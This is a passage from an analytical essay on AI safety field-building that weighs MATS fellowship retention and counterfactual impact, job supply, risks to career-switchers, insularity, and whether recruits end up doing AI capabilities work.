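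Clay thought it inefficient that more than one in ten fellows went on to another program at about the same level. A commenter disagreed, arguing that a fellowship pays for a career change and provides a mentor, and that some people naturally need six months of this and others three. On that view, the 11% are entering the field more slowly. Testing this would require checking how many of the 72 later got jobs, and how long it took them compared with people who did only one fellowship.

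### One date or several years?

All these figures describe what people were doing on one date. A MATS fellow who did three years of safety research but left a month before the survey would not count as retained. A fellow who spent those three years at a hedge fund and had just started a safety job would count, despite having contributed far less.

MATS's 80% is compatible with different rates of leaving because it pools alumni from early 2022 through late 2024. If 80% remain after an average of two years, and people leave at a steady rate without coming back, about 11% leave each year and 57% will remain after five years. If the average is three years, about 7% leave each year and 69% will remain after five.

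*What happens after we bring people into AI safety* (August 2026), by a participant in a summer residency for field-builders, argues that this gap in the evidence hides losses. Programs can easily count applications, completions and placements, but a placement still appears as a success if the person fits the job badly and is gone six months later. The essay describes a resident who arrived with good contacts and a firm plan for a career in the field, but quickly burned out and moved back towards a more conventional path.

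The same essay cites a survey of about 80 people working on AI safety, animal welfare and other causes, in which 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. That figure is a reason to measure departures from AI safety, but it isn't a departure rate, because the respondents chose to take part, some worked on other causes, and people who think about leaving often stay.

A commenter suspected that short contracts and grants cause people to leave, as they do early in academic careers, and proposed surveying new entrants about how they are paid. It would be especially useful to survey the independent researchers in the MATS figures. A researcher on a six-month grant and one with a permanent post both count as retained, but the first may have to leave when the grant ends.

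Clay lists retention one, two and three years after a fellowship as a question the dataset could answer. LinkedIn profiles usually give start and end dates, so someone could work out how long each person spent in the field, not just where they are now. People who delete a fellowship from their profile after leaving the field would still be missing. A program could avoid that by starting with its own list of participants, as BlueDot did, and checking the whole list every year.

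### Would they have entered the field anyway?

A program's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Retention can be high even when this effect is small. Suppose a fellowship admits only people who are already committed. If 80% of them are in the field later and 70% would have been there anyway, the fellowship has added ten people for every hundred it admitted. A course with 36% retention adds more if fewer than 26% would have entered by themselves. BlueDot estimated that its 2022 course added at most 20 of 342 people, or about 6%, and sped up a further 25%.

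MATS's fellows were far more likely to be headed for the field already. In the winter 2023–24 cohort, 37% said they would otherwise have spent that winter on alignment research, alone or with a mentor. The 43-point gap between this figure and the 80% doesn't measure MATS's effect, because the 37% is a guess about one winter and many of the others might have entered the field a year or two later anyway.

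Kidd says that MATS emphasises acceleration over conversion, meaning that it tries to help people who already want to do this work become good at it sooner. He argues that training a researcher takes a long time and requires mentors, who are scarce. Without MATS, he thinks, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a city with a research community and hope that a mentor answered their emails. If he is right, the share of alumni who work in the field is a poor measure of what MATS achieves. The time it saves them and the quality of their work would be better measures.

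In the 2024 survey, respondents said in 78% of cases that a publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. MATS's summary doesn't separate the two answers, so it is unclear how many were only the weaker "possibly". Ten per cent said the program had sped up their publication by more than six months and 14% by one to six months, while 8% said it had made the work much better. Respondents were judging a program that had paid them and introduced them to their colleagues, and the alumni who thought least of it may not have replied.

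A few respondents described drawbacks. One thought they would have become a better engineer by staying in their old job. Another said MATS had made them feel they had no place in the AI safety community and had slowed their involvement. A third would probably not have gone into technical research without the program, and was unsure whether the change was for the better. By the usual measure, the third case is a clear success for MATS, because the program probably brought someone into the field who would not have entered it otherwise.

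In 2023, Coefficient Giving surveyed a broader group about what had shaped their careers: 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Each listed their four most important influences without being given options. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a member of Coefficient Giving's grantmaking staff, reports that 60% named at least one program or organisation that the grantmaking team was funding. University groups came first with 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 20%. Only six people named MATS and five named the online version of AGI Safety Fundamentals, though both were still new in the years the survey mostly reflects, 2020 to 2022.

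80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites this survey when arguing that the field would not have grown nearly as much without active recruitment, even with the surge of interest in AI. The survey gives the claim some support, since it shows that people in the field remember these programs as important. But nearly everyone surveyed had stayed in the field or was on the way into it, so the survey can't show how many others took part in the same programs and went elsewhere. The staff member who reports the results also notes that Coefficient Giving found some of the respondents through the organisations it was assessing, and that people who knew who was asking may have been more likely to think of its grantees.

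Several organisations can also claim credit for the same recruit. The same article includes an account by Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, who had expected to go into finance. Nanda lists online writing, a summer camp, the effective altruism group at Cambridge, a call with 80,000 Hours and three internships as influences. On the call, 80,000 Hours helped by persuading Nanda to gather information instead of waiting to be certain, and by providing introductions. If every organisation on the list counted Nanda as a recruit, their combined total would include the same person several times.

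This evidence can't separate the effect of the programs from the effect of how they describe AI risk, because respondents named organisations and authors, not arguments. Eleven per cent listed the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is among the most pessimistic people in the field, but Yudkowsky has also written at length about how to reason well, and some readers came for that. In another account in the article, Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research describes joining a Harvard reading group and becoming more convinced that the problem was urgent, at least partly because language models were improving. Kaufman gives most of the credit to being around clever people who planned to work on the problem. The author picked these accounts, so they can illustrate how people enter the field but not how often each reason applies.

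A fellowship can change someone's career without enlarging the field. If a fellow takes a job that an equally good runner-up would have filled, the employer is no better off. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that hiring managers have money and a clear need for staff but find few people who meet their standard. Where that is true, an extra good candidate fills a post that would have stayed empty. This is less likely for junior posts that attract hundreds of applicants, where the runner-up may be another fellowship's graduate.

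### Comparing fellows with the applicants who just missed out

The most useful missing evidence is what happened to applicants who were narrowly rejected. No program discussed here has published a comparison between them and the people it accepted. MATS's 31-part 2026 analysis covers applications, mentors' ratings and alumni, but none of its main findings concerns the later careers of rejected applicants.

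MATS could compare the people who received offers in summer 2026 with the 63 on its waiting list. Those just above and just below the cutoff should have been similar when they applied. In a year or two, MATS could use public profiles to check how many in each group were in the field. If 80% of the fellows and 75% of those on the waiting list had stayed, most of the fellows would probably have stayed in the field without the program. If the waiting-list figure were 40%, MATS would have good evidence that the program had a large effect.

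One cohort is rather small for this comparison. With about 60 people in each group, MATS would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as 80% versus 57%. Pooling four such cohorts would reduce the detectable difference to about 11 percentage points. Some people on the waiting list will also get a place later, join another fellowship or succeed when they reapply, so the comparison would measure the effect of a MATS offer at that moment relative to the best alternative each person found. That is close to what a funder needs to know when deciding whether MATS should grow.

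Kidd regards many rejected applicants as very proficient, including some who have done AI safety research, and believes that they can't find better options. A follow-up would test that belief. The program would be less necessary than he thinks if most of them ended up working in the field anyway, but the argument for more places would be strong if most went elsewhere.

Randomising admission would provide even more convincing evidence. Kidd has discussed this as a hypothetical, asking what the main benefits would be if MATS did it for a cohort of more than 100 and learned the results 6 to 18 months later. He also pointed out that the risk would fall on "broader civilization", not on the participants, since a trial might turn away someone who would have done important work. This is a serious objection to drawing lots among all applicants, but a much weaker one near the admission cutoff, where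 mentors can barely tell candidates apart and, according to MATS's own figures, applications predict later ratings poorly. A program could admit its clear favourites as usual and draw lots for the last 30 places among 60 people it rated about equally.

### Do people with short timelines stay longer?

No published follow-up compares retention among people who held different beliefs about timelines when they joined. BlueDot asked its 2022 applicants about their experience and career plans. MATS has checked how its risk-ranking score, which doesn't cover timelines, relates to who gets selected, but not how it relates to who is still in the field later.

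People who expect AGI within a few years have a strong reason to keep working through a bad job or a gap between grants. But they may also leave sooner if they burn out or if AGI doesn't arrive by the year they expected. Or these beliefs may hardly matter once someone has a good manager and a salary.

Fellowships could test whether timelines predict retention by asking on the application form for the year by which the applicant thinks AGI is more likely than not, then tracking which of the people they admit stay in the field. Detecting a difference between 80% retention and 70% would take about 290 people with short timelines and as many with longer ones. That is more than any single MATS cohort, but several fellowships together could reach it. Timelines might not explain a difference in retention, because people with short timelines may also differ in age, experience and the kind of research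 they do. Applicants might also give the date they think the mentors want to hear, so fellowships should hide the answers from the people who choose the fellows.

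## What are the objections to recruiting by urgency?

A program can keep most of its alumni in the field and still do harm. It might persuade hundreds of people to train for jobs that don't exist, or to leave careers where they were doing more good, and a survey of the alumni who stayed would miss both. Some objections apply to any field that recruits quickly, and others only when recruiters say that time is short.

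### Are there enough jobs?

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of about three years of writing on hiring in the field, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish technical research fellowships in 2026. Nobody seems to publish a count of vacancies, but past growth allows a rough estimate. Between 2022 and 2025, the organisation-by-organisation headcount grew by about 40% a year. If the field began 2026 with 3,000 people and grew at that rate, it would add 1,200 posts. If a tenth of its staff also left, another 300 posts would open. That would make 1,500 openings for at least 2,000 fellows, and people who never did a fellowship will apply too.

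These calculations may overstate the surplus of people, since some fellows go back to university and others do more than one fellowship. They may also understate it, because the 3,000 is a guess, and starting from 2,000 people the same method gives only 1,000 openings. The retention figures of around 80% don't settle how large the surplus is, because they describe alumni of earlier, smaller cohorts.

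Most applicants never reach the job search. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, many fellowships accept under 3% of applicants. Many also take fewer people than they have room for, so a lack of places can't explain every rejection. Staff have little time to review each of the thousands of applications they receive, and the paper suggests that they reject many promising people more or less by chance.

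The field may also be training the wrong mix of people. Clay (2025), in *AI Safety's Talent Pipeline is Over-optimised for Researchers*, counted more than 20 full-time fellowships, of which only three were for people who didn't want to do research. None of those three accepted more than 2% of applicants. Yet leadership, policy expertise and media engagement ranked highest when 25 leaders in effective altruism said which skills were most valuable to recruit for. After finishing a selective fellowship for pre-university students, Clay expected the next step to be fairly easy, but spent six months applying for other fellowships without success.

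Clay thinks the imbalance sustains itself. Newcomers see research fellowships everywhere and conclude that research is the way in. Employers then treat a fellowship as evidence of commitment, even for jobs that involve no research. Clay imagines two candidates for a senior job managing people. One did MATS, became a researcher and rose to research manager. The other has an MBA, managed people at a technology company for years and discovered AI safety mid-career. Clay expects many employers to see the researcher as more committed, even if the manager had started an AI safety group outside work.

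A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would also have picked the researcher, but because they could teach a researcher to manage people adequately and couldn't give the manager enough technical understanding to set priorities. They said they cared much less about proof of commitment, and had hired several people who showed less of it than either of Clay's candidates. A former civil servant agreed, having once taught maths to a group of non-technical people at an effective altruism organisation, all of whom dropped out. This is a good reason to prefer researchers for jobs that involve directing research, but not for jobs such as press officer or head of finance.

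*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) describes an applicant's search for work in the field. Marais, a freelance web designer, came across 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027* film in late 2025 and was "immediately gripped" by the existential risks. Two career advice services said the field needed people with Marais's skills, though Marais didn't often see such jobs advertised. Over the next six months, Marais worked unpaid on the websites of two AI safety organisations, took a short BlueDot course and went to a conference. By June 2026, Marais had promising leads but no contract.

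One commenter on Marais's account argued that if demand for generalists were huge, nobody would need months of unpaid work to get a job. The commenter said the field should at least specify that it lacks *highly skilled* generalists. Ben West, who hires for these roles, asked how an employer could put that in an advertisement, worrying that "senior" puts off talented young people and "highly skilled" mainly tests applicants' confidence. *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* calls it an "employment marketplace failure" when people with useful skills can't find a role in a field that ought to be growing fast.

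The best reply is that the shortages are real, but most are of experienced people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists research managers, heads of operations, security specialists and people who combine technical and policy knowledge. Organisations looking for a senior operations manager mostly find junior people who are committed to the mission and senior people who are not. In *AI safety is maturing. Is its generalist talent pipeline?*, a 2026 set of interviews with employers and others involved in hiring, someone who matches candidates with jobs said that about half of the roles they filled each year were in or close to AI safety operations. But a leader at a small research organisation had solved their latest staffing problem through a referral and didn't consider hiring one of their main difficulties.

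A field can be "talent-constrained" and still have no jobs for most of the people who respond to that phrase. Recruiters could prevent much of this disappointment by saying which jobs are hard to fill and how much experience those jobs require.

Hiring more outsiders would help if they can learn the subject quickly. Several of the people interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist roles in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop might be enough. A commenter who had run a small AI safety organisation was sceptical, because people in the field see the problem in very different ways and a short summary of each view gives only the illusion of understanding. A manager who will decide which projects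 to fund probably needs that understanding, though an accountant may never need it.

Grants, which BlueDot and Coefficient Giving both offer, can also make it easier to switch. *A proposed strategy* suggests giving them to people who have attended a workshop, then matching the recipients with co-founders or advisers. The matching matters because a grant pays for someone's search but doesn't create a job. New organisations can create jobs, and by 2023 three alumni of MATS had started teams or organisations that were taking on researchers, including Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. MATS now says that 10% of its alumni from before 2025 have founded an AI safety organisation. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* expected donors connected to Anthropic to provide much more money soon. That money could fund many new posts, although someone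 would still have to manage the people in them.

Almost all of this would be true if AGI were 30 years away, so it is an objection to recruiting quickly, not to urgency. But a shorter timeline does weaken the case for recruiting beginners. Another commenter on the same article, who expected AI to outperform top experts by 2028, guessed that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with AI systems as researchers, and would already put less effort into finding beginners. Others replied that many recruits, including some high-school students, do useful work in under a year, and that much of a recruit's impact comes from helping people understand the situation, not from research. If the guess about beginners is right, though, the most urgent message is a reason to recruit fewer students, even though it makes more students want to apply.

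### Do people give up too much, too soon?

In 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon and what you can do about it*, Todd warns that "daily confrontation with existential stakes can be overwhelming" and that anyone who becomes prominent will meet people who think their work is deeply wrong. Besides the advice to keep a backup plan, Todd says that not everyone should work on AI. People who can't change jobs can donate, explain the issue to others or prepare to move later, and finishing college can be a sensible way to build career capital. Someone who has only watched the film about *AI 2027* won't have heard these warnings or this advice.

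One objection is that people are pushed to work on AI regardless of their skills, background or interests. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* had met dozens of people who seemed to be under this pressure, and couldn't see why someone with a decade's experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Another commenter replied that two doctors with public health backgrounds were doing exceptional work on AI risk. The same commenter said that Kairos, which runs SPAR, had tried to word its decision emails so that people whose strengths might lie elsewhere would consider other options, without discouraging those who take a single rejection too seriously.

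Several of the people profiled in the same article reduced their risk by pausing something instead of abandoning it. Marius Hobbhahn paused a PhD, did MATS and started Apollo Research. A grant removed most of Hobbhahn's worry about whether the move was financially responsible. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research wasn't for her, worked in web development and later founded a conference on AI. Adam Kaufman took time off from college for a job at Redwood Research and is still there. All three went on to do well, so their cases don't show how often a pause works out.

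Other accounts are less happy. Karen Maria Alston, commenting on Marais's account, had watched talented professionals spend months learning, networking and volunteering, then leave for other sectors. One of Alston's mentors was leaving the field because she had a family and needed an income. In separate interviews in 2026, 18 experienced professionals described their attempts to enter the field. At least three had left secure, well-paid jobs while supporting families, and seven had come to feel they couldn't keep going. People who are having trouble may be more willing to be interviewed, so seven in 18 is not an estimate of how many give up.

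It is risky to resign first and apply afterwards. Someone who applies to ten fellowships, with a 5% chance at each, has about a 60% chance of getting no offers (0.95¹⁰) if the results are independent. With a 3% chance at each, that rises to about 74%. The results won't be independent, because the same gap in a CV can count against someone in all ten applications, which makes getting no offers even more likely. If each application took 22 hours, as yeedrag's did for MATS, all ten would take 220 hours.

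Marais kept taking paid commissions, which limited the damage if the plan failed, but had to treat that work "like a side project". Marais had also heard rumours of exploitation. People who are worried about AI want to help, they often have to work for free before anyone will pay them, and others expect them to make sacrifices for the cause. Marais doesn't object to any one of these but thinks together they let organisations take advantage of people. Alston wondered whether the system selects people who can afford a long period of uncertainty over those who could contribute most.

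Todd's suggestion to try the field for five years is riskier for recruiters and organisers than for engineers. *Building the field of AI safety*, a review of field-building careers, lists "relatively weak career capital outside AI safety" among the drawbacks. Someone who has spent five years running AI safety retreats may find it hard to move to another field, although they will have learned to manage budgets and people.

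The objection that bears most directly on urgency is that a deadline makes it seem wasteful to finish a degree or save six months' living costs. If the forecast behind the deadline then changes, as many did in 2025, a recruiter can edit a web page, but the person who resigned may not get their job back. Waiting for an offer, a grant or a leave of absence might take a few months, which is a modest delay even for someone who has only four or five useful years left.

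Distress has more to do with catastrophe framing than with urgency, because the prospect of extinction in 2090 could also be overwhelming. There is little evidence on how often people become distressed. Kaufman, who already knew as a child that superintelligence would be frightening, imagined being "more depressed and confused" without the student group at Harvard, which suggests that contact with the field can help.

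### Does the field recruit people who already agree?

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that the field has built its own system for training and funding people and publishing their work, and has lost some of academia's safeguards by doing so. Many researchers live in London or the San Francisco Bay Area, where they work, socialise and sometimes live with one another. The article warns that people in such a small world may mistake groupthink for truth. Coefficient Giving, one of the funders the article discusses, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI. Coefficient Giving is also the main funder of Transformer, a publication about AI.

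Its main example is mechanistic interpretability, which studies an AI system's internal parts to work out how the system does what it does. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some academics who study language models complained that the new trainees ignored mainstream conferences and so kept reinventing existing methods. One expert's criticism doesn't show that the research is a mistake, but the duplicated work wastes effort, and it could plausibly happen when people learn about a subject only from others in the same circle.

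Recruitment can add to the problem even when every recruiter is honest. Suppose 1,000 people are qualified for the field, and 300 of them think the risk of catastrophe is high. If 10% of those 300 join but only 1% of the other 700 do, the field gains 30 people who think the risk is high and seven who don't. About 81% of the recruits would then think the risk is high, compared with 30% of all qualified people. A newcomer would see an apparent consensus even though nobody had changed their mind.

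Hiring narrows the field further. Nearly all the organisations interviewed for *AI safety is maturing* said or implied that they found people mostly through personal connections. Participants also described the field as young and demographically homogeneous, which makes it harder to deal with governments and other outside institutions. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told Transformer that connections are tempting because an employer has to vet a stranger from the internet but can simply message someone they know.

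A short timeline makes it easier to justify skipping outside review. Transformer quotes Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, as saying that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might see writing papers as standing around. Hobbhahn says even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper. But peer review in computer science isn't working well, and overworked reviewers increasingly leave the job to ChatGPT. A post on LessWrong can get detailed criticism in days, so speed doesn't always mean less scrutiny, although the critics there are more likely to share the author's assumptions.

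Some recruiters would put off the disagreements until later. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* says a workshop should aim for participants to leave wanting to join the field. It recommends covering several kinds of risk, because different things convince different people, but leaving out the field's internal debates. It says motivated participants can learn about those by themselves. A commenter doubted this, arguing that most people need help to understand a way of thinking very different from their own. Putting off these debates is also a problem because, by the time someone hears the best objections, they may have a grant, new friends and a job that depends on the original argument.

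The case for selecting people who believe in the mission is still strong, especially in a small organisation. Managers can't check every decision, and someone who doesn't care about the goal may pursue whatever is easiest to measure. One commenter on Marais's account noted that long involvement in the field suggests a person won't leave for the first better-paid job. *Building the field of AI safety* says that "dedication to the cause is critical" for field-builders, who have to inspire others. A commenter on *A proposed strategy* thought the field underrates the difficulty of switching as a test of commitment, but conceded that family obligations stop some committed people.

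MATS tries to get committed people to disagree with one another. In 2023, it told its fellows to "download but don't defer", meaning they should learn how their mentors think without simply adopting it. Fellows spent more time with one another than with mentors, and some changed mentors during the program. MATS mixed people from different research groups in housing and discussions, and after a month each fellow had to write a plan explaining which danger their project addressed and how it would help. These are sensible precautions, but they apply only to people MATS has already selected. MATS now also has the risk-ranking score, which measures how closely an applicant's priorities match its own.

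People can be committed to preventing a harm without agreeing on how likely or how near it is. A security engineer who thinks the risk is small and AGI is decades away may still be serious about reducing that risk, and could be a valuable critic of more worried colleagues. Programs could select for commitment and still admit this person by asking applicants to make the best case against their own view and grading their reasoning, not their conclusion.

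A commenter on *A proposed strategy* wrote that if AI is about to start improving itself, it might be worth making many decisions that damage the community in the long run in return for help now, as long as people make that trade consciously. A program that makes this trade depends on its timeline being right. If the timeline is wrong, the field will be left with a narrower range of people and less trust from outsiders than it needs.

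### Do recruits end up making AI more capable?

AI safety programs teach skills that companies also use to build more powerful AI. The reported share of alumni who do that work is small, but it depends heavily on the definition. Richards reports that 1.4% of respondents to MATS's 2024 alumni survey were "working/interning on AI capabilities", or one person out of 72. MATS lists three alumni in this category, but two replied too late to be included in the statistics. Counting them would raise the share to about 4%, or slightly less if other people also replied late. One of the three was on Anthropic's pretraining team, which carries out the first and largest stage of training a model. Another was working on startups meant to improve AI safety, so that person's inclusion is debatable.

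In Clay's fellowship dataset, 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, were at leading AI companies but not explicitly on safety teams. That figure might include people in policy or operations, and it would leave out anyone building more capable AI at a smaller company. It also assumes that everyone on a safety team does safety work, which some critics dispute because making a model more reliable can also make it more profitable.

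A member of MATS's staff has since said that there is one alumnus in a capabilities role for every eight in safety roles. If 80% of alumni work in safety, this would put 10% in capabilities, about seven times the 2024 figure. The staff member didn't define either kind of role, so the difference could come from how roles were classified, from non-response in 2024 or from a real change.

Writing for MATS, Kidd addressed the worry in *How MATS addresses "mass movement building" concerns* (2023). MATS reasoned that most of its fellows would have worked in AI anyway, since the typical fellow was already a graduate student in machine learning, computer science, maths or physics. It estimated that one more fellow focused on safety was worth five to ten typical capabilities researchers, because safety had more easy problems left to solve and most capabilities researchers worked on things that hardly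 mattered. MATS therefore argued that even if one to five people from each cohort went into capabilities, the good done by the others would far outweigh the harm.

A commenter later illustrated the argument with invented numbers. Suppose 10,000 people work on capabilities and 1,000 on safety, a ratio of ten to one. If a program adds 500 people to each side, the totals become 10,500 and 1,500, and the ratio falls to seven to one.

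The arithmetic is correct, but much worse programs would also pass the same test. With the same starting numbers, a program that sent 450 people into capabilities and only 50 into safety would still improve the ratio slightly, to 9.95 to one, though few people would want to fund it. The ratio improves whenever safety's share of recruits is larger than its existing share of the total, which here is only one in 11.

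What matters is how much each person changes the risk. The ratio is the right measure if each doubling of the safety workforce does the same amount of good, and each doubling of the capabilities workforce does exactly that amount of harm. The net benefit is then proportional to

ln(S) − ln(C) = ln(S/C)

where S is the number of people in safety and C the number in capabilities. Under this assumption, one more person has ten times as much effect in a field of 1,000 as in a field of 10,000. That is at the top of MATS's range of five to ten.

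If a doubling of the capabilities workforce does k times as much harm as a doubling of the safety workforce does good, the commenter's program is worthwhile only when

ln(1.5) > k × ln(1.05)

which means that k must be below about 8.3. Above that, the program makes things worse even though the ratio has improved to seven to one. Nobody has measured k. A person who thinks that most current safety research is useless, or that a faster race leaves everyone less time to prepare, should choose a high value. A person who thinks computing power limits progress in AI much more than the number of researchers should choose a low one.

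MATS's record is much better than an even split, so its case doesn't depend on such a fine judgement. At eight to one, an average alumnus in capabilities would have to do more than eight times as much harm as an average alumnus in safety does good for the programme to do net harm. But a few very influential people can skew an average. Suppose there are 80 alumni in safety and ten in capabilities. On MATS's lower estimate, in which each safety researcher offsets five typical capabilities researchers, the 80 would offset 400. If nine of the ten have a typical effect, the tenth would need about 391 times the typical effect for the ten together to cancel out the good done by the 80.

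That is unlikely for an employee but conceivable for the founder of a major AI company. Some critics argue that early efforts to warn people about AI risk helped bring about DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that field-building has therefore done more harm than good so far. Defenders reply that if field-building is to blame for the companies, it also deserves credit for the wider movement to prevent catastrophes, without which the world might be facing the same technology with less preparation. Neither side can prove its case, but a new recruit is unlikely to have that much influence today, when the AI industry attracts enormous investment without any help from safety programs.

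Selecting for commitment should reduce the number of recruits who move into capabilities work, but it may also make the field more insular. In 2023, MATS selected for commitment partly by advertising mainly within the AI safety community, paying much less than an industry internship and requiring some knowledge of the field. It has since advertised more widely and now welcomes technical researchers from other backgrounds, which could bring in new ideas as well as people who mostly want a good job in AI.

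Any program that teaches machine learning faces this objection, whether or not it mentions a deadline. A short timeline can make the risk seem either more or less acceptable. In the comments on its 2023 reply, MATS acknowledged that rapid growth is a risk and that more careful work seems prudent if timelines are long, but thought its own goals mattered more as timelines shortened. Yet a short timeline weakens a common justification for taking a capabilities job, which is to learn there and move to safety research later. Someone with 15 useful years left who spends the first three building more capable models would still have 12 for safety work, but someone with only three would have none. 80,000 Hours says it is difficult to decide whether to work at a leading AI company, and reports that some people would avoid these companies altogether.
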